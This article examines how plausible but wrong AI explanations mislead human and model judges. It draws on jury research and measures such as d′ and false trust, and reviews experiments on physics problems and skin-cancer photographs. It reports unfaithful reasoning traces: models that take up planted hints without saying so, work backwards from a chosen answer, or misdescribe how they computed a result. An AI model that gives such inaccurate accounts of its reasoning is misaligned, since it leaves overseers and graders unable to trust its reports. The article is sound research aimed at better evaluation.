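# How coherent but wrong AI explanations sway human and model judges, and which legal safeguards help

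## Judges, AI explanations and the courtroom comparison

People who use or test a language model often have to decide whether its answer is right, and the model usually gives reasons for that answer. Developers also give this job to a second language model, which reads the answer and the reasons and returns a verdict. Good reasons can help a person or model spot a mistake, but reasons that only sound plausible can lead them to accept it. Courts have faced a similar problem for centuries, because jurors must choose between persuasive accounts of events they never saw.

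Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) give a small example in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, who the girl is in Green Day's "21 Guns", meaning the song's music video. The model answered "Amanda Kessel", but the reference answer, a trusted answer obtained separately, is Lisa Stelly, who played one of the video's two protagonists. In its reasoning before the answer, the model placed the song on the album *American Idiot*, considered the possibility that the girl was a fan who took part in the shoot, and came up with Kessel's name. It then wrote "Let me make sure", but its check only repeated the claim and added that Kessel was the girlfriend of a friend of a band member.

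"21 Guns" is in fact from *21st Century Breakdown*. The mistake is easy to make because the band later recorded the song with the cast of the stage musical *American Idiot*. The rest of the reasoning doesn't contradict the wrong album, and Tu and colleagues use the case to show how reasoning that starts from a false claim can stay "locally consistent" and so mislead weaker model judges.

### The parties to an evaluation

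In these evaluations, a judge, either a person or a language model, decides whether a model's answer to a question is correct. An explanation is any text offered in support of the answer, whether or not it reflects how the model got there. Tu and colleagues write *q* for the question, *r* for the model's reasoning and *a* for its answer, which is correct if it matches the reference answer *a\**. They write the judge's verdict as *J(q, a)* when the judge sees only the question and answer, and as *J(q, a, r)* when the judge also reads the reasoning. A verdict of 1 means "correct" and 0 means "incorrect". Researchers use the answer-only condition as the comparison group, so any effect of the explanation on the judge appears as a difference between the two verdicts.

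Much of the grading of AI systems now depends on such verdicts. Human graders remain the standard for open-ended answers, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers use language models in their place. Verdicts are also used in training. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, point to process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning to provide a training signal. If a reward model gives high scores to convincing errors, training will produce more such errors.

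Experts read explanations too. In healthcare, according to Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, developers are exploring language models for clinical decision support, where a readable explanation can help to win the trust of clinicians and patients. Some idea of how much weight people put on the text comes from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They collected 1,000 research papers from 2024 and 2025 on chain-of-thought, the practice of having a model reason step by step in writing. In 217 of them a central claim depended on the written steps being a true account of the model's computation. The share was higher among the medical papers, 14 of 35. (GPT-4o did the classifying from excerpts, so the count is itself a set of verdicts by a model judge.)

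### What an explanation records

The judge may read a model's reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, or a post-hoc explanation. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer, like the passage about Amanda Kessel. A post-hoc explanation comes after the model has settled on its answer and is meant to support it.

The company that sells the model partly decides which of these a judge gets to read. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead of traces. Anthropic tells developers that the reasoning text they receive is always a summary, and its guide to *Extended thinking* says a different model writes it. Google's guide to *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted record of the reasoning with an optional summary beside it. An outside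 auditor may therefore be judging text not written by the model that gave the answer.

The trace looks like the most trustworthy of the three, since the model writes it first and can use it when answering. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to its answer. For Barez and colleagues, this means that the conclusion depends on the stated steps, no important cause is missing, and the reasoning is sound. Traces often don't meet this standard. In one experiment they review, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. Models usually adopted it and wrote out a justification, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4", an analysis of the model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of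 0.8 because 0.8 would lead to 4. These models are now well behind the best, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem, but a written derivation still doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for cases where the model's answer is determined before the reasoning trace begins. A reader also can't easily tell which steps in a trace affected the answer. Du and colleagues cut traces off after each step, had the model continue many times from that point, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. One geometry trace contained two self-checks that read almost alike, but only the second changed the probability of the final answer, raising it from about 52% to about 94%.

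A summary omits whatever the trace left out, and the summarising model may omit more. Post-hoc explanations are even weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer. In the study by Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the post-hoc explanations for DeepSeek-R1's answers, which it had played no part in finding. A model may do no better when explaining its own answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its internal activity combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". But when asked how it got the result, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Herrewijnen and colleagues say this happens because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about that process.

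However, faithfulness and correctness are separate. A model can faithfully report the bad reasoning that led it to a wrong answer, and a proof invented after the fact can be valid, just as the digit-carrying method does give 95. A judge who can check each step has little need to know where the steps came from, but one who cannot check them loses a reason to trust the explanation, because the text may not record any process that tends to reach right answers.

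### Coherence and truth

This second judge can still assess the explanation's coherence, which is the degree to which its parts fit one another, whether or not they are true. Coherence is weak evidence of truth, as the "21 Guns" trace shows. Its sentences would still fit together if Amanda Kessel's name were replaced throughout with any of a thousand other women's names. At most one of those thousand traces would name the right person, so coherence cannot identify her. Correcting the album would not help either, because a trace that began from *21st Century Breakdown* could lead to Kessel just as smoothly. A consistent account only has to contain statements that could all be true together, so once a false premise is in place, each new detail only has to agree with what is already there.

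A coherent explanation should sway a judge only to the extent that right answers come with one more often than wrong answers do. As an invented example, suppose a model gets half its answers right and writes coherent explanations for 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. A coherently explained answer then has a 95/(95 + 90), or about 51%, chance of being right, barely up from 50%. If only 30% of the wrong answers came with a coherent explanation, the chance would be 76%. Developers train language models to write coherent and helpful text, which is a reason to worry that the first case is closer to the truth.

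Incoherence is more informative than coherence. A contradiction proves that an explanation contains an error, because two contradictory statements cannot both be true, but the answer may still be right. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment when it adds up the perimeter.

Agreement among the sentences of one explanation is also weaker evidence than agreement among several witnesses, because the sentences all come from a single source. Some legal rules require corroboration, which is support from evidence whose errors do not depend on the original source.

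In a trial, rival accounts can fit the same evidence. In *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, the psychologists Reid Hastie and Nancy Pennington (1996) set out one prosecution story and four defence stories from the former American football star's murder trial. The prosecution said that Simpson had left his own blood at the scene and carried the victims' blood home. In one defence story, a detective had planted the bloodstains, and in another, investigators had contaminated the samples through careless handling. All three stories are coherent and explain the stains.

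### The story model of jury decisions

Hastie and Pennington were applying their own theory, the story model, which they had been developing since the early 1980s. Evidence reaches a jury out of order, spread over many witnesses and full of gaps. According to *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987), jurors turn this material into a story in which events give people goals, people act on them and consequences follow. They fill the gaps from their own knowledge. They learn the possible verdicts and the requirements for each from the trial judge's instructions, then look for the verdict that best matches the story. For example, a juror whose story has the defendant "pinned against a wall" must decide whether that amounts to being "unable to escape", which a verdict of self-defence requires. The model's distinctive claim is that jurors base their decision on the story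 rather than on the raw evidence.

Jurors' confidence depends on several properties of the story. Coverage is how much of the evidence the story accounts for. Coherence, in Hastie and Pennington's usage, combines consistency (no contradictions within the story or with evidence the juror believes), plausibility (a match with how things usually happen) and completeness (no missing parts). This is broader than coherence as used above, because plausibility draws on the juror's knowledge of the world. Uniqueness also matters, because if a second story is also coherent, belief in either one falls. A close fit between story and verdict adds to confidence too. A juror can be satisfied on all these points without asking hard questions about who supplied the evidence, and Hastie and Pennington conclude in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* that jurors give too little weight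 to the credibility of sources.

In the interviews that provided early evidence for the model, jurors who chose different verdicts had built different stories, although they understood the verdicts in the same way. In a memory test, people were more likely to "recognise" sentences from the story behind their verdict, including sentences they had never heard. But the model's developers recognised that jurors might have decided first and made up the story afterwards, as a post-hoc explanation of their own verdict.

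To find out whether stories cause verdicts, Pennington and Hastie varied how easy each story was to build. They played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences of prosecution evidence followed by 50 of defence evidence. Each side's sentences came either in story order, following the sequence of the original events, or in witness order, as the witnesses had given them at the trial. The students then chose between murder and not guilty. The percentages who chose murder were:

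| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All four groups heard the same hundred sentences, but the conviction rate ranged from 31% to 78%. Story order helped whichever side had it. The experiment was small, with about 32 students per group if the groups were equal, and the students heard only one case and did not deliberate. Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident than the rest, although the theory's uniqueness principle would suggest that two good stories lower confidence. Pennington and Hastie took this as a further sign that the strength of the rival story matters, but acknowledged that they had not predicted it.

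The trial had no reference answer either, so the study could not count mistakes. The study still showed that order can lead people away from the right verdict, because one of the arrangements made that verdict less common, whichever verdict it was.

Later work supports the central role of coherence. *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model* reports that a computer model of explanatory coherence, given the stories that people had built, reached the same verdicts as those people. Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, argues that people also reshape the facts to fit a conclusion as they move towards it, which makes the conclusion seem better supported than it is. According to *How Well Do Jurors Reason?*, some jurors build a single story, ignore the evidence against it and end up very certain, while others build several stories and test them against the evidence.

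### From jurors to judges of AI answers

Someone who judges an AI's answer may be in a worse position than those students. The explanation is already in the equivalent of story order, with its steps arranged to lead to the conclusion. It usually supports one answer, and no opposing lawyer offers a second account that would reduce its uniqueness. If explanations affect judges of AI answers as stories affect jurors, then legal and forensic safeguards are worth trying in AI evaluation. Candidates include corroboration rules and sequential unmasking, in which a forensic examiner records a first judgement before seeing information that could bias it.

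The comparison could fail in several places. Jurors assemble their own stories from scattered testimony, while a judge who receives a finished explanation may be more or less suspicious of it. Hastie and Pennington worked mainly on criminal cases and warned that only further studies could show where else their model applies. A physics derivation, for example, has no motives or goals to hold it together. Training may also matter, since the four trial judges they observed seemed to rely on stories too, but spent much more time than jurors on credibility and the strength of the inferences. Their model is also a theory of human thinking. A language model that accepts the "21 Guns" answer might do so for different reasons, which only experiments on language models can uncover. These experiments have an advantage over research on juries, because researchers can count how many wrong answers a judge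 accepts when a reference answer exists.

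## Measuring whether explanations mislead a judge

To get that count, a researcher needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong against reference answers. The researcher then randomly assigns each judge to the answer-only condition or to a group that also reads explanations, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the explanations.

The researcher must score right and wrong answers separately. Right-answer acceptance, *R*, is the share of right answers that judges mark as correct. Wrong-answer acceptance, *W*, is the share of wrong answers that they mark as correct. In the earlier notation, where a verdict *J* of 1 means "correct":

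*R* = P(*J* = 1 | *a* = *a\**)

*W* = P(*J* = 1 | *a* ≠ *a\**)

An experiment on fingerprints shows why a study needs both matching and non-matching pairs. In *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) gave 44 fingerprint examiners and 44 untrained people 24 difficult pairs of prints each and asked whether the prints in each pair came from the same finger. The examiners recognised 77% of the true matches and the untrained people 70%, a small difference. But the untrained people also wrongly declared a match for 52% of the pairs from different fingers, compared with 12% for the examiners. A test with only true matches would have missed most of the examiners' skill.

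### Discrimination and leniency

If explanations raise both *R* and *W*, the judges may have become more willing to say "correct", whatever the answer. Signal detection theory, a standard framework for yes-or-no judgements, separates this leniency from discrimination, which is how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones. The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge a stronger or weaker impression of correctness. The strength of these impressions follows one bell curve for wrong answers and another for right answers, which sits higher on the scale but overlaps the first. The judge says "correct" whenever the impression passes some threshold.

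Discrimination, written *d′* ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, so a lower *c* means a more lenient judge. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

*d′* = z(*R*) − z(*W*)

*c* = −½ [z(*R*) + z(*W*)]

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A judge who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a *d′* of 0.

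Suppose judges accept 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones without explanations, and 84% and 50% with them. Their *d′* is 1 in both cases, but *c* falls from 0 to −0.5. With explanations, the judges accept many more wrong answers, although their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hasn't changed. An evaluator could undo this effect by having them require more evidence before judging an answer "correct". Changing that threshold would not restore *d′* if it had fallen.

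Benk and Miller found a shift of this kind. They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Compared with people who had no AI, *c* was lower by 0.19 among those who saw its recommendation and by 0.34 among those who also saw an explanation. Neither accuracy nor *d′* differed significantly between the groups, so a study that reported only accuracy would have found nothing. (Their *c* measures readiness to say that a theme is present, which is not quite readiness to say that the AI is right.)

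Judges can also be too strict. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets on AI advice and looked at cases where the AI contradicted a person's first judgement. People switched to the AI's view 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a *d′* of only about 0.4, with a threshold so high that people rejected most of the correct advice.

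### The base-rate trap

The most familiar score is accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. If *b* is the share of answers that are right (the base rate), then

accuracy = *bR* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *W*)

When *b* is large, *W* hardly counts. Compare a judge who accepts everything with one who accepts 85% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, on two invented sets of 100 answers:

| | Accuracy with 90 right, 10 wrong | Accuracy with 50 right, 50 wrong |
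|---|---|---|
| Judge who accepts everything | 90% | 50% |
| Judge who accepts 85% of right and 20% of wrong answers | 84.5% | 82.5% |

On the first set, the judge who never catches an error comes out ahead.

A model judge can have high overall accuracy while accepting most invalid feedback. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check AI feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would be about 91% accurate, slightly below the roughly 92.5% it would score by accepting everything.

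*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for choosing judges by a score based on *R* − *W*, which does not depend on the base rate. *R* − *W* is a good, simple summary, but it still changes slightly with leniency. In the example with a constant *d′* of 1, it drops from 38 points to 34.

The trap also affects anyone who uses a judge to estimate how often a model is right. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the share of answers judged correct, *p*, is a mixture:

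*p* = *bR* + (1 − *b*)*W*

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that a judge who calls everything correct gives every model a perfect score. The remedy is to measure *R* and *W* on a calibration set of answers with known labels, then solve for *b*:

*b* = (*p* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*)

The calibration set has to include the same kind of explanation as the real evaluation. For example, suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and without explanations its judge accepts 90% of right answers (*R*) and 50% of wrong ones (*W*). The judge accepts 82% of all answers, and the formula correctly returns 80%. If explanations raise *R* to 95% and *W* to 70%, the judge accepts 90% of all answers, and an evaluator using the old rates would conclude that the model is right 100% of the time.

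### Five conditions in one experiment

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati ran the basic experiment with five groups of 25 people, using DeepSeek-R1's answers and explanations from DeepSeek-V3. Each person judged R1's answers to eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a competitive Indian entrance exam, four of which it had got wrong. The researchers chose people without expertise in the subjects and paid them 25 cents per correct verdict. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either the reasoning trace, a summary of it, a post-hoc explanation of up to 250 words, or a two-sided explanation arguing for and against the answer.

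The table gives the published rates, with *d′* and *c* calculated from them. "False trust", the paper's own measure, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Condition | Right-answer acceptance | Wrong-answer acceptance | *d′* | *c* | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
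| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

The abstract concludes that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The acceptance rates for traces do not fit this description. Compared with the answer-only group, people who read traces accepted about 15 points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, and their *d′* was the highest of the five groups. Post-hoc explanations fit the description better, since people who read them accepted four points more of the wrong answers than the answer-only group did. But they also accepted almost 14 points more of the right answers, so they too were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

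All of these differences are uncertain because each condition produced only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Even if every judgement were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the four-point rise would run from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 18. The gain in *d′* from traces is about 0.4, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.9. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that traces inform people, but it also doesn't support the claim that they don't.

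The choice of questions is also a weakness. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and two of those four had wrong answers. Half the judgements of wrong answers in each condition were therefore about the same two mistakes. One unusually convincing trace or weak post-hoc explanation could have moved the result by several points.

The evidence for two-sided explanations is somewhat stronger. They were the only kind to lower acceptance of wrong answers by more than a few points while also raising acceptance of right ones. In a regression that allowed for differences between people and between questions, Palod and colleagues found that people were significantly more accurate with two-sided explanations than with answers alone. People also accepted significantly more wrong answers with post-hoc explanations than with two-sided ones. However, the paper's simpler comparisons of rates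 are consistent with no difference in either case. People shown traces were also about as accurate as people shown two-sided explanations (60.5% against 60.4%), although Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that only two-sided explanations improve discrimination.

The arguments against an answer didn't have to identify a real fault either. For one integral that the model had solved correctly, the argument against its answer listed mistakes that would have led to the other options on the exam. A reader who couldn't do the integral would learn which mistakes were possible, but not whether the model had made one.

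### Why false trust is hard to compare

False trust tells a user how often an accepted answer will turn out to be wrong. It depends on the base rate as well as on the judge:

false trust = (1 − *b*)*W* / [*bR* + (1 − *b*)*W*]

In this experiment *b* was one half. If people with traces kept the same acceptance rates, their false trust would drop from 42% to 7% when 90% of the answers were right, and rise to 87% when 10% were right. Researchers cannot compare false trust across two studies unless the share of wrong answers is the same in both.

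Even with the base rate fixed, false trust reflects both leniency and discrimination. It then depends only on the ratio *R*/*W*, which forensic researchers call the diagnosticity ratio, and stricter judges tend to get better ratios. The invented judges with a *d′* of 1 have a false trust of 31% at the stricter threshold and 37% at the more lenient one. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in eyewitness research in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*. Early studies used the diagnosticity ratio and found that witnesses were better at telling guilty from innocent suspects when they saw the people in a police line-up one at a time. Later work showed that this ratio could not separate better discrimination from a change in willingness to pick someone.

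All four kinds of explanation brought false trust below the answer-only level while maintaining accuracy, according to the rates in Palod and colleagues' appendix, although they say that only two-sided explanations did.

### Familiarity and perceived helpfulness

Before seeing the model's answer, each person said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Each cell below gives accuracy, then false trust.

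| Condition | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
| Summary of trace | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

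People who said they knew the solution were most accurate with the answer alone or a short summary, and much less accurate with a trace or a two-sided explanation. The others were more accurate with each kind of explanation than with the answer alone. Explanations plausibly help people who have no other basis for judging and distract people who already have a good answer.

The table is weak evidence for this, though, because it spreads fewer than 1,000 judgements over 15 cells. The procedure also differed for people who said they knew the solution. They had to enter their own answer before they saw the model's, which may have changed how they used the explanation. False trust is especially hard to compare across the columns, because the model may have been right more often on problems that people found familiar.

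How helpful people found an explanation was a poor guide to its value. They called 83% of the post-hoc explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written them, but only 57% of the traces. The published percentages imply that when people found a trace helpful, they accepted 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones. When they did not, they accepted 53% and 22%, so they distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better. People were asked about helpfulness after giving their verdict, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. Still, the type of explanation with the highest ratings also had the highest acceptance rate for wrong answers.

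### Designing the test

A new study should start with questions that have reference answers. Wrong answers that a model gave on its own are best, because they come with the kind of explanation judges will see in practice. If there are too few, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends planting known errors among already verified cases. For an explanation study, this means asking a model to support a wrong answer.

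The judge must see correct answers as well as wrong ones, so that false alarms can be measured. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the best AI reviewer caught 71 of them and the worst 30. But Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a high count might reflect a habit of flagging everything. *EduPanel* (2026) reports both rates. Experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the errors when the planted rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. Because detection depends so much on the size of the errors, a pilot should check that the planted errors are neither obvious nor impossible to find.

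Robson and colleagues advise using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, partly because a common adjustment can distort *d′* when the numbers are unequal. Since z is infinite at 0% and 100%, researchers often add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of items before calculating *d′*. For a judge who accepts every answer, this correctly gives a *d′* of 0 with 50 right and 50 wrong answers, but it gives 0.85 with 90 right and 10 wrong answers.

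A test in which half the answers are wrong may understate how often people accept wrong answers in ordinary use, where errors are less frequent. In *You shall not pass*, a study of identity checks, people became more lenient when fake IDs were rare, although their *d′* did not change. A second version of the test with a realistic share of errors would show how large the difference is. Model judges can be affected by the mix of sample verdicts in their instructions. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that when most of those verdicts were acceptances, a model judge's acceptance rate rose 20 to 30 points above the human consensus. Every condition should therefore use the same instructions and sample verdicts.

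Researchers should randomly assign which explanation accompanies each answer. A person should judge each answer only once, because they may remember it, but a model can judge the same answer under every condition in separate sessions. Drawing each judge's items at random from a large pool keeps two mistakes from supplying half the data. Judges should give a yes-or-no verdict even when unsure, and report their doubt separately. Robson and colleagues show that examiners' performance looks better than it is when they can answer "inconclusive" and researchers exclude those cases.

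Confidence ratings also protect against a weakness in *d′*, which assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they are not, a change in leniency can look like a change in discrimination, and Levi and colleagues warn that larger samples only make this false finding more certain. Researchers studying logical reasoning seem to have made this mistake for years. On older measures, people appeared worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusions were believable. According to *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, later researchers who used confidence ratings found that believable conclusions changed how readily people accepted an argument but not how well they discriminated.

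With confidence ratings, a researcher can calculate *R* and *W* at several thresholds, from "certainly correct" down to "possibly correct". Plotting z(*R*) against z(*W*) gives a line whose slope, *s*, is the width of the wrong-answer curve divided by that of the right-answer curve. Levi and colleagues recommend this measure:

*d*ₐ = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [z(*R*) − *s* z(*W*)]

It equals *d′* when *s* is 1. In memory experiments *s* is usually about 0.8, but judgements of AI answers may differ.

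The last step is to calculate how many judgements the study needs. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number in each group when comparing two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, whose average is *p̄*:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a rise in wrong-answer acceptance from 30% to 40% takes about 356 judgements of wrong answers per group. Detecting a rise from 54% to 58%, like the one for post-hoc explanations, takes about 2,400 per group. With 100 judgements per group, as in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, a study could reliably detect a rise from 54% only if it were about 19 points or more. Detecting a gain in *d′* as large as the one for traces would take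 about 300 right and 300 wrong answers per group.

These figures assume independent judgements, but verdicts from the same judge tend to be correlated because some people are more lenient than others. If each judge sees *m* wrong answers and the correlation between verdicts from the same judge is *ρ*, the researcher should multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With four wrong answers per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the number of judgements needed in each group rises from 356 to about 463, which requires 116 judges per group instead of 89.

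## Human judges who cannot check the answer

Most people who look at a photograph of a mole cannot tell whether it is cancerous. If an AI calls it a melanoma and explains why, they can judge the explanation by little except how reasonable it sounds. Researchers have recently put people in roughly this position using skin photographs, trivia questions, news headlines, medical exam questions and proposals for new ventures.

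In most of these experiments, people give their own answer after seeing the AI's, and the researchers count agreement with the AI as acceptance. When a question has only two possible answers, agreeing or disagreeing amounts to judging the AI's answer correct or incorrect. To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers need to compare people who saw the AI's answer and explanation with people who saw only the answer. If they used people who had no AI as the comparison group, the difference would also include the effect of the answer.

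### Lay people and skin cancer

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 people without medical training. Each person judged 12 photographs, half showing melanoma and half harmless moles, once with the AI's help and once without. The researchers picked the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and stated confidence. One group saw only these, while other groups also saw a heat map of the regions behind the prediction, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images.

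The table gives the change in accuracy from unaided judgement, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

There were only two possible diagnoses, so when the AI was wrong, any drop in people's accuracy meant an equal rise in their acceptance of wrong answers. Showing the prediction alone raised that acceptance by 14.6 points, and showing it with an explanation raised it by 21.1, so the explanation added 6.5 points. The explanation also added 4.8 points to acceptance of right answers. For both right and wrong answers, the prediction alone accounted for roughly two-thirds of the total effect.

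When the AI was wrong, the written explanation lowered people's accuracy by about 5 extra points, after adjusting for age, experience of skin disease and other differences. This effect is statistically significant but imprecise (95% interval 0.3 to 9.3), because each person saw only two wrong predictions.

People with written explanations still improved the most overall, which is the base-rate trap again. Suppose an explanation adds Δ*R* to right-answer acceptance and Δ*W* to wrong-answer acceptance, and the AI is right with frequency *b*. When both changes are positive, the explanation raises accuracy only if

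*b* > Δ*W* / (Δ*R* + Δ*W*)

For the written explanations, this threshold is 6.5/(4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%. The AI's accuracy was 83%, well above the threshold. If the AI had been right half the time and the explanations had shifted acceptance by the same amounts, people would have done slightly worse with them than with the prediction alone. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, made a similar point when she told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that wrong advice hurt lay people more than right advice helped them, and that they benefited overall because the model was very good.

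GPT-4V wrote the explanations post hoc, to justify diagnoses made by a separate image classifier. According to Xu and colleagues, it rarely invented a visible sign. More often it cited a standard warning sign of melanoma that was only partly present or hard to make out. In one case the classifier mistook an irregular but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V cited the mole's asymmetry, colour and border. A dermatologist would check these features, and the photograph did show something like them, so a lay reader could compare the text with the photograph and feel that the photograph confirmed it.

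People also seem to have followed the explanations without getting much from their content. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, written explanations improved lay people's accuracy even if the dermatologists had rated them poorly. When the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy, so an evaluator could not have found the mistakes by looking for hesitant answers. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, and more tentative text might have done less harm.

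### The physicians' apparent resistance

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Much of the coverage was about its second experiment, in which the AI's mistakes seemed to have almost no effect on 153 primary care physicians. The physicians had a harder task than the lay people. They looked at a photograph of a skin condition and typed in up to three possible diagnoses, with help from an auto-complete list of 445 diseases. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time.

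Explanations did not add to the benefit of the AI's answer. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that, in the published results, physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation. The difference was not statistically significant. The preprint's 95% interval for it runs from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 4, so explanations could cause a large harm or bring a small benefit.

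When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own training. But their accuracy started near 11.5%, so it had very little room to fall. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been misled with no change in accuracy. Lay people chose between only two diagnoses, so switching to the AI's wrong answer would always lower their accuracy. Counting how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis would test their resistance much better.

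The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which removes the difference in difficulty. They called a person "deferential" if that person answered correctly only on cases the AI also got right. The deferential share was about 7 points higher among students than among physicians, with an interval from 0.4 to 13. This measure has a related weakness, because it also counts people who would have failed the cases the AI got wrong anyway, so it may measure skill as well as deference.

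There is still good reason to expect training to help. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, whereas for a less experienced reader it "may become part of the evidence". The physicians' confidence partly supports this. Its correlation with their accuracy was 0.49 when they had written explanations, compared with 0.08 when they had no AI. The explanations did not make them more accurate, but they had a better idea of when they were right. Even so, physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view.

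### More agreement without better decisions

A skilled dermatologist could have corrected the mole classifier, but in some tasks nobody can be sure of the answer when they have to decide. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 320 people one of two such tasks. Half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a class, from facts such as study time, absences and the parents' education. The other half predicted whether a person in US census data earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, predicted each case and was right about 70% of the time.

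The answer-only group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw an explanation from GPT-4o in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right. The text appeared word by word so that people would read it.

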